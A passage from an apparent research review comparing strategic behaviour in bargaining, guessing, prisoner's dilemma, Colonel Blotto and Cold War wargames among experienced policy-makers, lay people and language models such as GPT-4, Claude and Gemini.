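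LeVeck and colleagues think experience explains the difference. Within the experienced group, those with longer careers offered more and demanded more. Because people with longer careers also tend to be older, the researchers checked a third sample of 1,007 online workers, who varied widely in age but had no such careers. They found no strong tendency for older people to demand more. That makes age a less likely explanation but doesn't show that bargaining for a living changes people, since those who insist on a decent share may be the ones who get promoted.

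The results may also depend on who was playing whom, since the experienced players knew that they faced other experienced players and the students knew that they faced students. A former official might offer $43 out of fairness or because they expect another former official to refuse $35. The second motive is a best response and involves no generosity. Demands are easier to interpret, because accepting an offer pays the same whoever made it. But a chance at $100 matters little to a senior executive, who can refuse a low share to make a point without giving up much. The researchers found no effect of income, which participants reported themselves.

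LeVeck and colleagues see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where poorer countries have turned down agreements they considered unfair, even though almost any agreement would leave them better off than none. This example offers some support, but it is harder to interpret than the experiment because climate negotiators meet repeatedly. A country that refuses a bad deal may be protecting its position for the next round, as the store did in the reputation models.

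A much larger study of politicians supports half of the finding. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, gave a hypothetical ultimatum game to about 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The politicians offered 54% of the money on average, while earlier studies of the general public put the usual offer at about 40 to 43%. But the minimum they would accept, roughly 25 to 30%, was similar to the public's. The study had no comparison group from the general public, and no real money was at stake, though the researchers cite reviews which found that real money makes little difference in this game.

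The politicians also cared who the other player was. They offered 8.5 percentage points more to members or supporters of their own party than to those of an opposing party, and demanded 7.5 points less from their own side. The gap was largest with ordinary citizens. Out of 1,000 euros, dollars or francs, politicians offered 643 to a citizen who supported their party and 527 to one who supported an opponent. With fellow politicians, the figures were 505 and 449.

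The instructions had told the politicians that the money was unrelated to politics and that the other player would never know who they were. On the stated payoffs, party should have been irrelevant unless it predicted what the other side would accept. The politicians brought party considerations from their working lives into the game anyway, so they did not treat the stated game as complete. Looking after one's supporters may be sensible in politics, but here it could not win votes.

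### Officers, officials and the public

In a 1997 experiment, the political scientist Alex Mintz and his colleagues gave senior US Air Force officers a task closer to real foreign policy than bargaining over a sum of money. The officers chose a response to a fictional international crisis on a computer that recorded which information they looked at and in what order. The results supported a two-stage process, in which the officers tended first to discard any option that failed on a consideration they regarded as essential, and only then to compare the rest.

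In an expected-payoff calculation, by contrast, a larger prize can always justify a larger risk of disaster, as it could in the standoff in the previous section. Someone who begins by ruling out every option that might lead to disaster never considers that trade. This is one form an expert's caution could take, and a model could estimate every probability very well and still lack it. The rule gives no answer if every option carries some risk of disaster. It can also be dangerous, because an officer whose "essential" consideration is looking strong will discard the peaceful options first.

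In 2006, Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave a counterterrorism problem to students and military officers. The groups differed significantly, and the researchers warned against using students as stand-ins for people who make such decisions.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. He pooled 162 comparisons from experiments run on both groups and reanalysed 12 waves of foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. Where the groups' opinions differed, much of the gap came from elites' demographic characteristics, such as education and sex, rather than any special expertise. Sheffer and colleagues describe similar results for politicians, who made the same decision-making mistakes as citizens in several studies and often misjudge public opinion, although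 their careers depend on it.

Kertzer's evidence is the broadest, but it comes from experiments that change one detail of a scenario and measure how much people's answers move. Suppose a threat to an ally raises support for using force from 20 to 30% among the public and from 50 to 60% among officials. The effect is 10 points in both groups, even though support is 30 points higher among officials. Kertzer's finding is therefore compatible with the differences that LeVeck and colleagues observed. It does undermine the assumption that experience makes people think in a fundamentally different way, so a claim that it does in a specific task now needs evidence from that task.

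### Two Cold War games at RAND

The richest evidence on how strategists behave in a nuclear crisis comes from wargames, in which people play the leaders of countries in an invented conflict. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) used archives to compare two wargames run in the 1950s by the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Both were called "Cold War Game", but players used nuclear weapons repeatedly in one and never in the other.

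RAND's mathematicians designed the first game. Its players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies of five commodities, under fixed rules for trade, alliances, sabotage and war. The designers wanted to keep the players' judgement out of the game. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, wrote that a player "acts as something like an analogue computer", receiving inputs and producing decisions. In one session the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied the United States and the Soviet Union. The final round ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

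RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built a rival game, which they ran four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region played its leaders and could try anything the referees considered feasible. The referees sometimes leaked secret moves or passed on false information. A separate team played "nature", introducing famines, deaths of important people and other events beyond any government's control. Three senior foreign service officers joined the fourth round, which took a month of nearly full-time work.

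W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that the players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticised. If this is typical, it complicates any comparison with language models, because models learn from what strategists have published, which may be bolder than what the same people do in a game.

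Emery attributes the contrast to realism. He argues that realistic play engaged the social scientists' emotions and, through them, a moral sense that the players rarely put into words. The abstraction of the mathematicians' game suppressed both. If fear of retaliation were enough to produce restraint, he reasons, both groups should have shown it.

A less flattering explanation for the mathematicians' wars is the game's rules. A table fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. If a country had not been attacked the year before, it could lose 30% of its population to a rival that had not itself been hit that year, but only 15% to one that had. The highest loss in the table was 40%. If several attacks hit a country in one year, only the worst counted. These rules rewarded striking first and limited the damage from a nuclear exchange. Players who bombed early may have had ordinary moral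 feelings but treated the stated rules as the whole game.

Emery acknowledges that the records reveal little. RAND recorded the mathematicians' entire two-week game but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings. He also says those players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. Instructions may also explain the social scientists' restraint, since most teams were told to act as they thought their governments would, and no government was using nuclear weapons in 1955. But the American team was free to follow whatever strategy it thought best, and it also held back.

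### Restraint in the MIT games

The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adapted the social scientists' design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) covers 26 of these games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included diplomats, military officers and civilian nuclear strategists. According to Emery's account of Pauly's findings, players used nuclear weapons in only two games, both times when American troops faced serious defeat, and the participants regretted it afterwards. Otherwise, players held back against opponents with and without nuclear weapons, even when a nuclear strike would have helped them on the battlefield. Elite players were more reluctant than non-elite players to use nuclear weapons.

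The reasons they gave sound much like the textbook. According to Pauly, the main ones were deterrence, the limited practical use of the weapons, and reputation with allies, the public and other countries. Players seldom said using nuclear weapons would be immoral. Emery thinks moral feeling influenced them anyway, but that the professional language of strategy left no room to express it. That may be so, but their silence could equally mean they had no moral objection.

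Experienced strategists talk about deterrence and credibility even while refusing to escalate, so this vocabulary doesn't show that a player is following textbook strategy. To compare them with models, a researcher has to look at whether those concepts alone settled the decision or the player also considered how this particular opponent would react.

### The story about computer players

Research on language models sometimes draws a stronger lesson from RAND's history. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared security experts with language models, cites Emery for the claim that early military efforts to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also increased nuclear use.

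Emery's article doesn't show whether machines use nuclear weapons more readily than people. People made the decisions in both of the games he compares, including the one with the hydrogen bombs, though Helmer described them as something like computers. Emery does say that the mathematicians' game encouraged RAND to move towards computer-based gaming. The history supports the more modest claim that people may escalate more readily in an abstract game with fixed losses than in a realistic one.

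RAND later built true computer players. In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, Levin and Builder (1982) describe a system for the Department of Defense that automated the whole wargame, from the force calculations to the decision-makers. They wanted the reasons for each move to be explicit and reproducible so that analysts could argue about them. Language models lack that advantage because they can give different answers to the same prompt, and their written reasoning may not show what caused their choice.

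### How far the games can be trusted

Wargames carry no risk of death, which could distort players' behaviour. They might escalate out of curiosity, or show restraint that they would abandon under real attack. Of 77 participants in the MIT games, 65% reported an "extreme" or "intense" degree of emotion, but that is not the same as fearing for one's own family. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), an early RAND paper on the problem, set out to compare escalation in three gaming experiments with escalation in real crises.

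Some games also push players to act. In the social scientists' game at RAND, the referee could ask a player who wanted to pass a turn to justify it and could suggest reasons to reconsider, whereas real leaders can often wait. The absence of nuclear use in that game is a little more impressive because this rule favoured action. In other games, the same pressure could cause escalation that the players would not otherwise have chosen.

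Players have also shown poor judgement in games. Averch and Lavin (1965), in *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, studied hand-played nuclear crises and found that political leaders often failed to adapt their policies to the practical limits on command and control of their forces. Leaders' decisions didn't match actions lower in the chain of command, and even a cautious policy offers little protection if the leader misunderstands how the military can carry it out.

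Most of the experts were American. LeVeck and colleagues recruited American elites, more than half of Sheffer's politicians held office in the United States, and the strategists at RAND and MIT were largely American. At RAND, Americans played the Soviet Union, so those games may be good evidence of how American specialists imagined Soviet leaders, but not of how Soviet leaders would have behaved. The studies also included only people willing to take part. Sheffer and colleagues reached 85% of the members of Belgium's Walloon Parliament but only 10% of the German Bundestag.

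### Which differences are well supported

The best-supported difference between experienced policy-makers and lay people is that policy-makers make higher offers in the ultimatum game. Two studies with different samples found this, although the gap was only $4 in $100 in the study that used its own comparison group. The evidence that policy-makers also demand more is weaker, because LeVeck and colleagues found this and Sheffer and colleagues did not. It is plausible that policy-makers reason more deeply in guessing games, which would fit the newspaper contests, where trained players reasoned further than students. But only one of the guessing-game studies tested people with careers in policy.

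Experienced players held back from using nuclear weapons in 24 of Pauly's 26 games. The evidence that lay players are less restrained is weaker, because it comes from a smaller comparison within the same kind of game.

There is no good evidence that experts are more cautious in general. A negotiator who refuses anything below $31 runs a greater risk of leaving with nothing than one who would accept $25, and the American grandmasters passed up a certain $4 for a chance at much more. In the bargaining studies, both experts and lay people are far from the equilibrium offer of almost nothing, so a model that proposed 1% would stand out as clearly among students as among diplomats. Researchers need experts mainly to detect smaller differences and to study crises in which students have no relevant experience.

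## Laboratory games played by models and by lay people

Researchers have mostly compared language models with people in the standard games of experimental economics, and most of the people were students, online workers or volunteers. Some were attending conferences on game theory or decision-making, but none of the groups in this section consisted of diplomats, officers or security officials. The results can therefore show whether models play more literally than ordinary people, but not how models compare with experienced strategists. They are mainly evidence about equilibrium play and the rational-opponent assumption.

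### Guessing lower than people

In the number-guessing game, recent models usually guess lower than people do, which puts them closer to the equilibrium of 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game that other researchers had already run with people, collecting 50 answers from each model for each version. Each prompt described the opponents, for example as undergraduates or the audience of a game theory conference.

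Two of the versions copied Nagel's original experiment, with a target of either two thirds or half of the average. The table gives the average guesses, and its last row gives roughly the number that would have done best against the students.

| Player | Target: two thirds of the average | Target: half of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
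| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Best guess against the students | 24.5 | 13.5 |

All five models guessed lower than the students in both versions, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated play. But a lower guess isn't always better, and no model did well in both versions. In the two-thirds version, the GPT models came within 3 of the best guess, while Llama missed it by about 22, much more than the students' average did. In the half version, Claude was almost exactly right, while the GPT models guessed 6 or 7 too high because they barely adjusted to the new fraction.

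The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents, so they weren't assuming that everybody is perfectly rational. In two versions with 18 players, all five guessed lower against the audience of a game theory conference than against first-year students. Gemini's average fell from 23.3 to 7.4 and Llama's from 15.9 to 0.7. In the original experiment, the students had averaged 29.3 and the conference audience 19.0, so the best guesses were about 19.5 and 12.7. Gemini and Llama apparently overestimated how rationally players described as experts would guess. They also guessed less than 1 on average against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking. If this pattern carries over to advice, a model told that the other side has sent an experienced negotiator may overestimate how closely that person will follow game theory.

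It is not entirely clear whether the prompts called for imitating undergraduates or beating them. The prompts described the model as belonging to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. In the two-thirds version, a model imitating an undergraduate should guess about 37, and one trying to beat undergraduates should guess about 24. All five models guessed below 24, so on either reading they overestimated the students' reasoning.

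Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds version rose from 22.2 to 33.5, most of the way to the students' figure. When they turned the game into a television contest in which players put stones into a pot, Llama's average fell to exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 versions.

Not all language models guess low. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested older Llama models of different sizes. In the two-thirds version, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) guessed 53 on average, and one with 405 billion guessed 17.7. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports reasoning between level 0 and level 1, shallower than that of human subjects in earlier experiments.

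### The dominant strategy with two players

The models missed the easy solution to the two-player game, which is to guess 0, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 22 and 50, their average, 36, is equally far from both, and taking two thirds of it lowers the target to 24, which is closer to 22. Game theorists call 0 a weakly dominant strategy because it never does worse than another number and sometimes does better.

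Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers from models to the two-player game, half against students and half against conference audiences. None explained that 0 was the dominant choice. GPT-4o sorted the explanations and may have made mistakes, but the guesses against students also suggest that the models missed this. Those guesses averaged between 18.7 and 26.0, depending on the model, even though any guess above 0 risked losing for no benefit.

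One of GPT-4o mini's answers in the two-player game shows how this happened. The model supposed that students might guess around 50, took two thirds of that to get 33, allowed for some players thinking further, and chose 22. This familiar method is sensible with 18 players, when one guess hardly affects the average, but it ignores the fact that with two players, each guess makes up half of the average. Someone who applied game theory literally would have chosen 0, which cannot lose against one opponent.

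A low guess doesn't show that a model has understood the two-player game either. Llama averaged 0.9 against the conference audience but never gave the dominance argument. Across all 16 versions, about 60% of its explanations reasoned all the way down to the equilibrium. That reasoning happens to give the right number with two players, but the same guess usually loses with eighteen.

People make the same mistake. When other researchers ran the two-player game, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0. The models' failure therefore doesn't set them apart from lay players, or even from many trained ones. It shows that a model can look close to equilibrium on average without being good at finding solutions.

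### Cooperation and the last round

Models differ widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games in 51,906 trials. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites a review of one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people cooperated about 37% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models' rates pool ten different games, most of them played for ten rounds against the same opponent.

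Affonso finds much more agreement in coordination, where the models scored from 0.62 to 0.85, and in strategic depth, where they scored from 0.54 to 0.90. The depth score combines number-guessing, the centipede game and a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. Under Affonso's rules, the lower request wins whenever the two add up to more than 20, which they always do. The players should therefore undercut each other down to 11, but Affonso lists the equilibrium as 15. This makes the depth score questionable, and similar scores can also hide differences as large as those in the guessing game.

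The last round of a repeated game is the clearest test of backward induction. In the basic prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The models' prompt specified ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth, so defecting in that round earns more points whatever the opponent does.

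Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none. Affonso cites earlier research showing that people usually cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds in prisoner's dilemmas of known length. The models' figures again pool several cooperation games, not just the prisoner's dilemma, and cover only about 70 games for Claude and 60 for Gemini. Even so, a gap this large between the two models is very unlikely to be chance.

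Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, 54% of ninth rounds and none of the tenth and last rounds, whereas the full equilibrium requires defection from the first round. This was a good way to play against many of its opponents, which were simple programs. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which calculating players cooperate for most of the game.

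GPT-5 Nano came closer to the equilibrium and would have done much worse against tit-for-tat. It cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, and only 2% of the time after an opponent had cooperated. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it used backward induction, assumed the opponent would defect anyway, or had a fixed habit of defecting.

Claude Opus 4.6 does not seem to have adjusted its play for the end of the game. It cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5% after it had defected. Its last-round cooperation rate may therefore mostly reflect how many opponents were still cooperating.

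The prompts contained only the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice. A model that defects in the last round is treating the stated points as all that matters. Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in that round, so Claude may have valued something besides the points, as the politicians did in the ultimatum game when they favoured their own party. Affonso notes that Claude may instead not have applied backward induction. Its choices fit both explanations, and its written reasoning may not reveal the real cause.

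### How far the differences between models can be trusted

Affonso attributes much of the variation in cooperation to the company that trained the model. Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus and Sonnet, all cooperated about 70% of the time. But models from the same company can also differ greatly. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time, its successor GPT-5 mini 6%, and the larger GPT-5.4 48%. Among Google's small models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An organisation that tested one version of a model would therefore know little about how often the next would cooperate.

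Some of the gaps between models come from differences in their opponents. Affonso tested sixteen mostly cheaper models against each other as well as against programs, but tested nine of the most capable models only against programs. The choice of opponents affects the cooperation rate of any model that returns cooperation and punishes defection. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, cooperated 40% of the time, about 32 points less than Opus 4.6. But its opponents had defected in half of the preceding rounds, compared with 28% for Opus. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each kind as it actually did, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher. This is only an estimate, because a model's own behaviour affects how often its opponents cooperate. The same adjustment would hardly change GPT-5 Nano's rate, because that model defected whatever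 its opponent had done.

### What extra reasoning changes

In prisoner's dilemmas of known length, two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, clearly applied formal theory more literally than lay people did. Both models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zheng and colleagues tested them on games that Pedro Dal Bó had designed for human subjects, using prompts that adapted the original instructions and cast the model as an undergraduate. People had cooperated 10% of the time in the one-round game, 10% in the two-round game and 21% in the four-round game. Neither model ever cooperated in the one-round game, and neither did so more than about 3% of the time in the longer ones.

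They defected almost as often in another version of the game, where the theory no longer required it. Each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points a round, mutual defection earned each 35, and a lone defector got 100. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 4 × 65 = 260 points. Defecting at once earns 100 in the first round and an average of 3 × 35 = 105 over the remaining rounds, or 205 in total. Neither player gains by defecting first, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

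Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in this repeated version of the game, and formal theory doesn't single out either one. People cooperated 38% of the time, o1 4% and R1 1%. The two models behaved as if the answer to the one-round game still applied. Advice based on that assumption would be more pessimistic about cooperation than the theory warrants, and in a long relationship it could lead to large losses.

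But longer reasoning doesn't always lead to defection. Claude 3.7, which also reasoned at length before answering, cooperated 41% of the time in Zheng's four-round game, about twice as often as people. Affonso compared three pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning version in each pair scored higher on strategic depth, but cooperation rates differed little: 39% with reasoning against 40% without for Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% against 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 37% for DeepSeek-R1 against 31% for the related DeepSeek-V3.

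Part of the higher depth score came from the centipede game, where Affonso measured how often a model stopped at the point that backward induction prescribes. A model therefore scores higher by taking the money early. But the American chess players in the experiment by Levitt and colleagues earned far more by passing, so a higher score on this game does not necessarily mean higher earnings.

R1's results also differ greatly between the two experiments, from almost no cooperation in Zheng's games to 37% in Affonso's. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Zheng's data show that wording alone can have a large effect. One version told players that the game had a zero probability of continuing after the first round, which makes it the same as the one-round game. People cooperated about 10% of the time under either description, but Claude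 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time when the game was described as one round and 100% of the time when the description mentioned continuation. It seems to have responded more to that mention than to the stated probability.

Extra reasoning also did not help much against a predictable opponent. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, R1 did worst of the six models against the program that tended to repeat its losing moves, losing by an average of 53 points. Claude 3.7 was the only model to beat that program, and its margin of 13 points was about half the margin people achieved.

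### Knowing the pattern and not using it

Players who predict their opponent correctly can still choose badly. In *Battle of the Sexes*, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a player gets 10 points if both choose that player's favourite and 7 if both choose the other's. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Over repeated rounds, people often settle into taking turns.

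GPT-4, released in 2023, chose its preferred event every round against a program that alternated between the two events, so their choices matched only every other round. Over ten rounds, this earned GPT-4 5 × 10 = 50 points. Following the program's pattern would have earned it 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, and from the third when it was only observing the game. When playing, however, it did not choose the best response to its predictions. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in the fifth round. In a further experiment with 195 people recruited online, participants coordinated more successfully with GPT-4 when it made a prediction first.

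The result separates two explanations for poor strategic advice: misjudging the opponent and failing to use a forecast of the opponent's play when choosing a move. Here GPT-4 wasn't assuming a perfectly rational opponent, and it already had the information it needed about the opponent. It did better when a prompt connected its forecast to its choice. The newer models in Affonso's experiment may or may not still have this weakness. Their overall coordination scores don't show whether they do, because the scores combine several games and opponents.

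GPT-4 also showed that a player can choose an equilibrium action without equilibrium reasoning. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it began by cooperating but never cooperated again after a single defection, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. Defection is the equilibrium choice in a game of known length. But Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round, and suggested that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again. Its defection therefore looks more like retaliation than the result of reasoning backward from the last round.

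### When a model resembles the human average

Some models reproduce people's choices quite closely, at least on average. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The visitors had played one-round games with two options. The payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, but it ranged from 0 to 10 for cooperating alone and from 5 to 15 for defecting alone, giving 121 different games.

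Only some of the 121 games are prisoner's dilemmas. In a game where cooperating alone pays 8 and defecting alone pays 7, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so equilibrium play can mean cooperating. Averaged over all the games, the equilibrium involves cooperating 50% of the time, and people cooperated 48% of the time. Someone who equated formal theory with selfishness would therefore misread a model that followed the theory in these games.

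The Llama model followed the human pattern across the games, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). The Qwen model was closer to the equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for people. The Mistral model cooperated 72% of the time and did not closely match either people or the equilibrium. All three models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain why Llama played more like people and Qwen played closer to the equilibrium.

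The similarity between Llama's choices and people's is partly a product of the procedure. When the researchers asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices were almost random. They rewrote the prompts repeatedly, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to discard answers with logical errors, though nobody had discarded the festival visitors' illogical answers. They also avoided words such as "cooperate" and "opponent", which seemed to make models recall standard games instead of using the payoffs. The procedure alone cannot explain the similarity, because it produced three very different patterns from three models.

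A similar average can also hide a different mix of players. The original researchers classified about 30% of the visitors as "envious", meaning that they cooperated only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector. Another 17% always cooperated, and others looked mainly at the best or the worst possible outcome. Llama cooperated most in exactly the games where the envious type would cooperate, so it may have matched the visitors' average without their mix of types.

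Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4's choices were hard to distinguish from human ones in most games. GPT-4 was more cooperative than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma and more generous in a trust game. That was reasonable evidence about GPT-4, but Affonso's range shows that any claim about how much language models cooperate now has to name the model.

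### A game without a simple textbook answer

A model may remember the famous answers to the number-guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma, but the Colonel Blotto game has no single choice to remember. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) used a version in which two presidential candidates each spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the one who wins more states wins the match.

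An obvious plan, dividing the trips almost equally with 12 in one state and 11 in each of the others, loses to a rival who abandons one state and makes 12 trips to each of the other eight. Abandoning two states frees enough trips to beat that plan, and so on. But a majority requires five states, so a candidate who abandons too many has no margin for error. Every fixed plan loses to some other plan, so in equilibrium a player must choose at random among many plans. To do well in a tournament, a player needs a plan that beats as many of the actual entries as possible. Crises are more like this game than the guessing game, in that a leader has no standard answer for predicting what a particular rival will do.

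Dagaev and colleagues ran three tournaments in which every plan played every other. About 200 people entered each tournament, with one plan apiece. The first tournament had no models, the second added one plan from each of several models, and the third had 207 plans from people and 207 from 26 models. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models.

The human plans clearly won, but the top ten exaggerates their lead. They came from 207 different people, while most of the models submitted between five and twelve plans each, so the human entries had more variety and more chances of an exceptional score. Some of the models were also very small. The published scores for the third tournament imply that the average human plan earned about 238 points out of a possible 413 and the average model plan about 175. Four models did better than the average person: Gemini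 2.5 Pro with 294, Grok 4 with 291, GPT-5 with 277 and o3 with 268. The ten best people scored between 340 and 357. The leading models of 2025 were therefore better at this game than a typical volunteer but well short of the best volunteers.

Many of the models' plans relied on obvious numbers. In the third tournament, 43% of their allocations ended in 1, compared with 19% of people's. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that 11 was attractive because it was an equal share. About 27% of the models' plans were nearly equal divisions, compared with 7% of people's. The most successful type of plan had more than 11 trips to each of five states and a few to the other four, since a few trips can win a state that the rival has abandoned. Nearly half of people's plans had five strong states, compared with only 19% of the models'.

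One human plan won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third. It assigned 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips. Many of the other leading plans also used 21, which narrowly beats a rival who has chosen the round number 20. An entrant can see the value of this by guessing which numbers other people like, without knowing equilibrium theory.

The volunteers were neither experienced strategists nor typical members of the public. Dagaev and colleagues recruited them through YouTube and their own social media, and offered signed popular science books as prizes. Their median age was 23, and more than half had a background in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science. People who enter a tournament like this probably enjoy strategic puzzles.

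Dagaev and colleagues attribute the human players' success to rules of thumb that worked against many kinds of plan. The players could submit a different plan for each tournament but made only modest changes when models joined the field, so their wins should not be credited to a more careful reading of their opponents.

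## Bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who follows the theory literally earns much less than they could when playing against people. With 100 units to divide, backward induction leads the proposer to offer 1 and keep 99. Suppose, for illustration, that human responders accept 20% of offers of 10, 50% of offers of 25 and 95% of offers of 45. The proposer's expected earnings are the amount kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

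| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (illustrative) | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 45 | 55 | 95% | 52.25 |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer 45. An offer of 1 would earn as much only if about 53% of responders accepted it, which is hardly possible if just a fifth accept 10. An offer of 50 would earn slightly less than an offer of 45, even if everybody accepted it.

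A model's high offer, like those of the experienced policy-makers, may reflect either fairness or an expectation that low offers will be refused. Its responses to offers are easier to interpret. A model that accepts an offer of 1 is playing the equilibrium and considering only the money.

### What models offer and accept

Several language models offer about as much as people do, or more. In Affonso's experiment, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money. People offered an average of 40% across 37 earlier studies, and the experienced policy-makers tested by LeVeck and colleagues offered 43%. OpenAI's newest models offered less, but offers near or above the human average are common enough among models to rule out a general claim that they play this game literally.

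Models also make humanlike offers when researchers ask them to play particular people. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gave models profiles based on respondents to an international values survey. The models offered 41 out of 100 on average and often refused low offers. This shows that a model can imitate people in the ultimatum game. The result is less surprising than it sounds because the experiments are nearly as famous as the theory, so a model's training data may describe offers of 40% as often as the equilibrium solution.

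Models may follow the theory more closely as responders. Teo concludes from earlier studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that models make more equal offers than people but reject fewer unfair ones. People tend to be more consistent in what they offer and what they accept. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites evidence that responders are more likely to refuse offers lower than those they would have made themselves. A model that offers 45 and accepts 10 therefore differs from an unusually fair person. It is doing what a purely selfish player should do against people, whether or not it worked this out.

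According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that models reject low offers, as people do, unless they are instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. A model that accepts an offer of 1 after such an instruction is following it, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what it would do for a client who had only asked for a good deal.

Affonso also tested the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share at the same time. In the standard version, both get what they asked for if the demands total 100% or less, and nothing otherwise. Any two positive demands that add up to exactly 100% form an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict a particular demand. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%. Two players who each demanded 41% would be sure of a deal but leave 18% of the money unclaimed, so models can be too cautious as well as too greedy. When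 different models played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51% and were unrelated to how often a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a company couldn't use a test of cooperation to predict how hard its model would bargain.

### Whether better reasoning lowers offers

An early experiment suggested that models would become more literal as their reasoning improved. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the ultimatum game with 100 coins, each supposedly worth $100, and compared the results with data from classroom experiments. Neither model was a reasoning model in the current sense. To improve GPT-4's reasoning, the researchers added ten examples of human choices to the prompt, then a written reason for each.

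Without examples, GPT-4 offered 50 almost every time. With examples and reasons, its most common offer was 40 in three of the four settings tested. This small shift brought GPT-4 to the human average that Affonso cites, though Kitadai and colleagues interpret it as a move towards the theoretical offer of 0. Offering 40 may also earn more against real people than offering 50.

GPT-4's responses changed more. With examples, it almost always accepted offers above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less. Its behaviour without examples was less orderly. It accepted offers just below half less often than people did, and became even less willing to accept as offers rose above half. Refusing 10 coins still isn't equilibrium play, because it meant giving up $1,000. The examples may also have caused the change mostly by showing GPT-4 what people do, rather than by improving its reasoning.

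The results don't show newer models moving steadily towards the equilibrium. The lower offers from OpenAI's newest models fit the prediction by Kitadai and colleagues, but the offers of 40 to 50% from Anthropic's models do not. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its reasoning ability did, though that analysis didn't cover ultimatum offers specifically.

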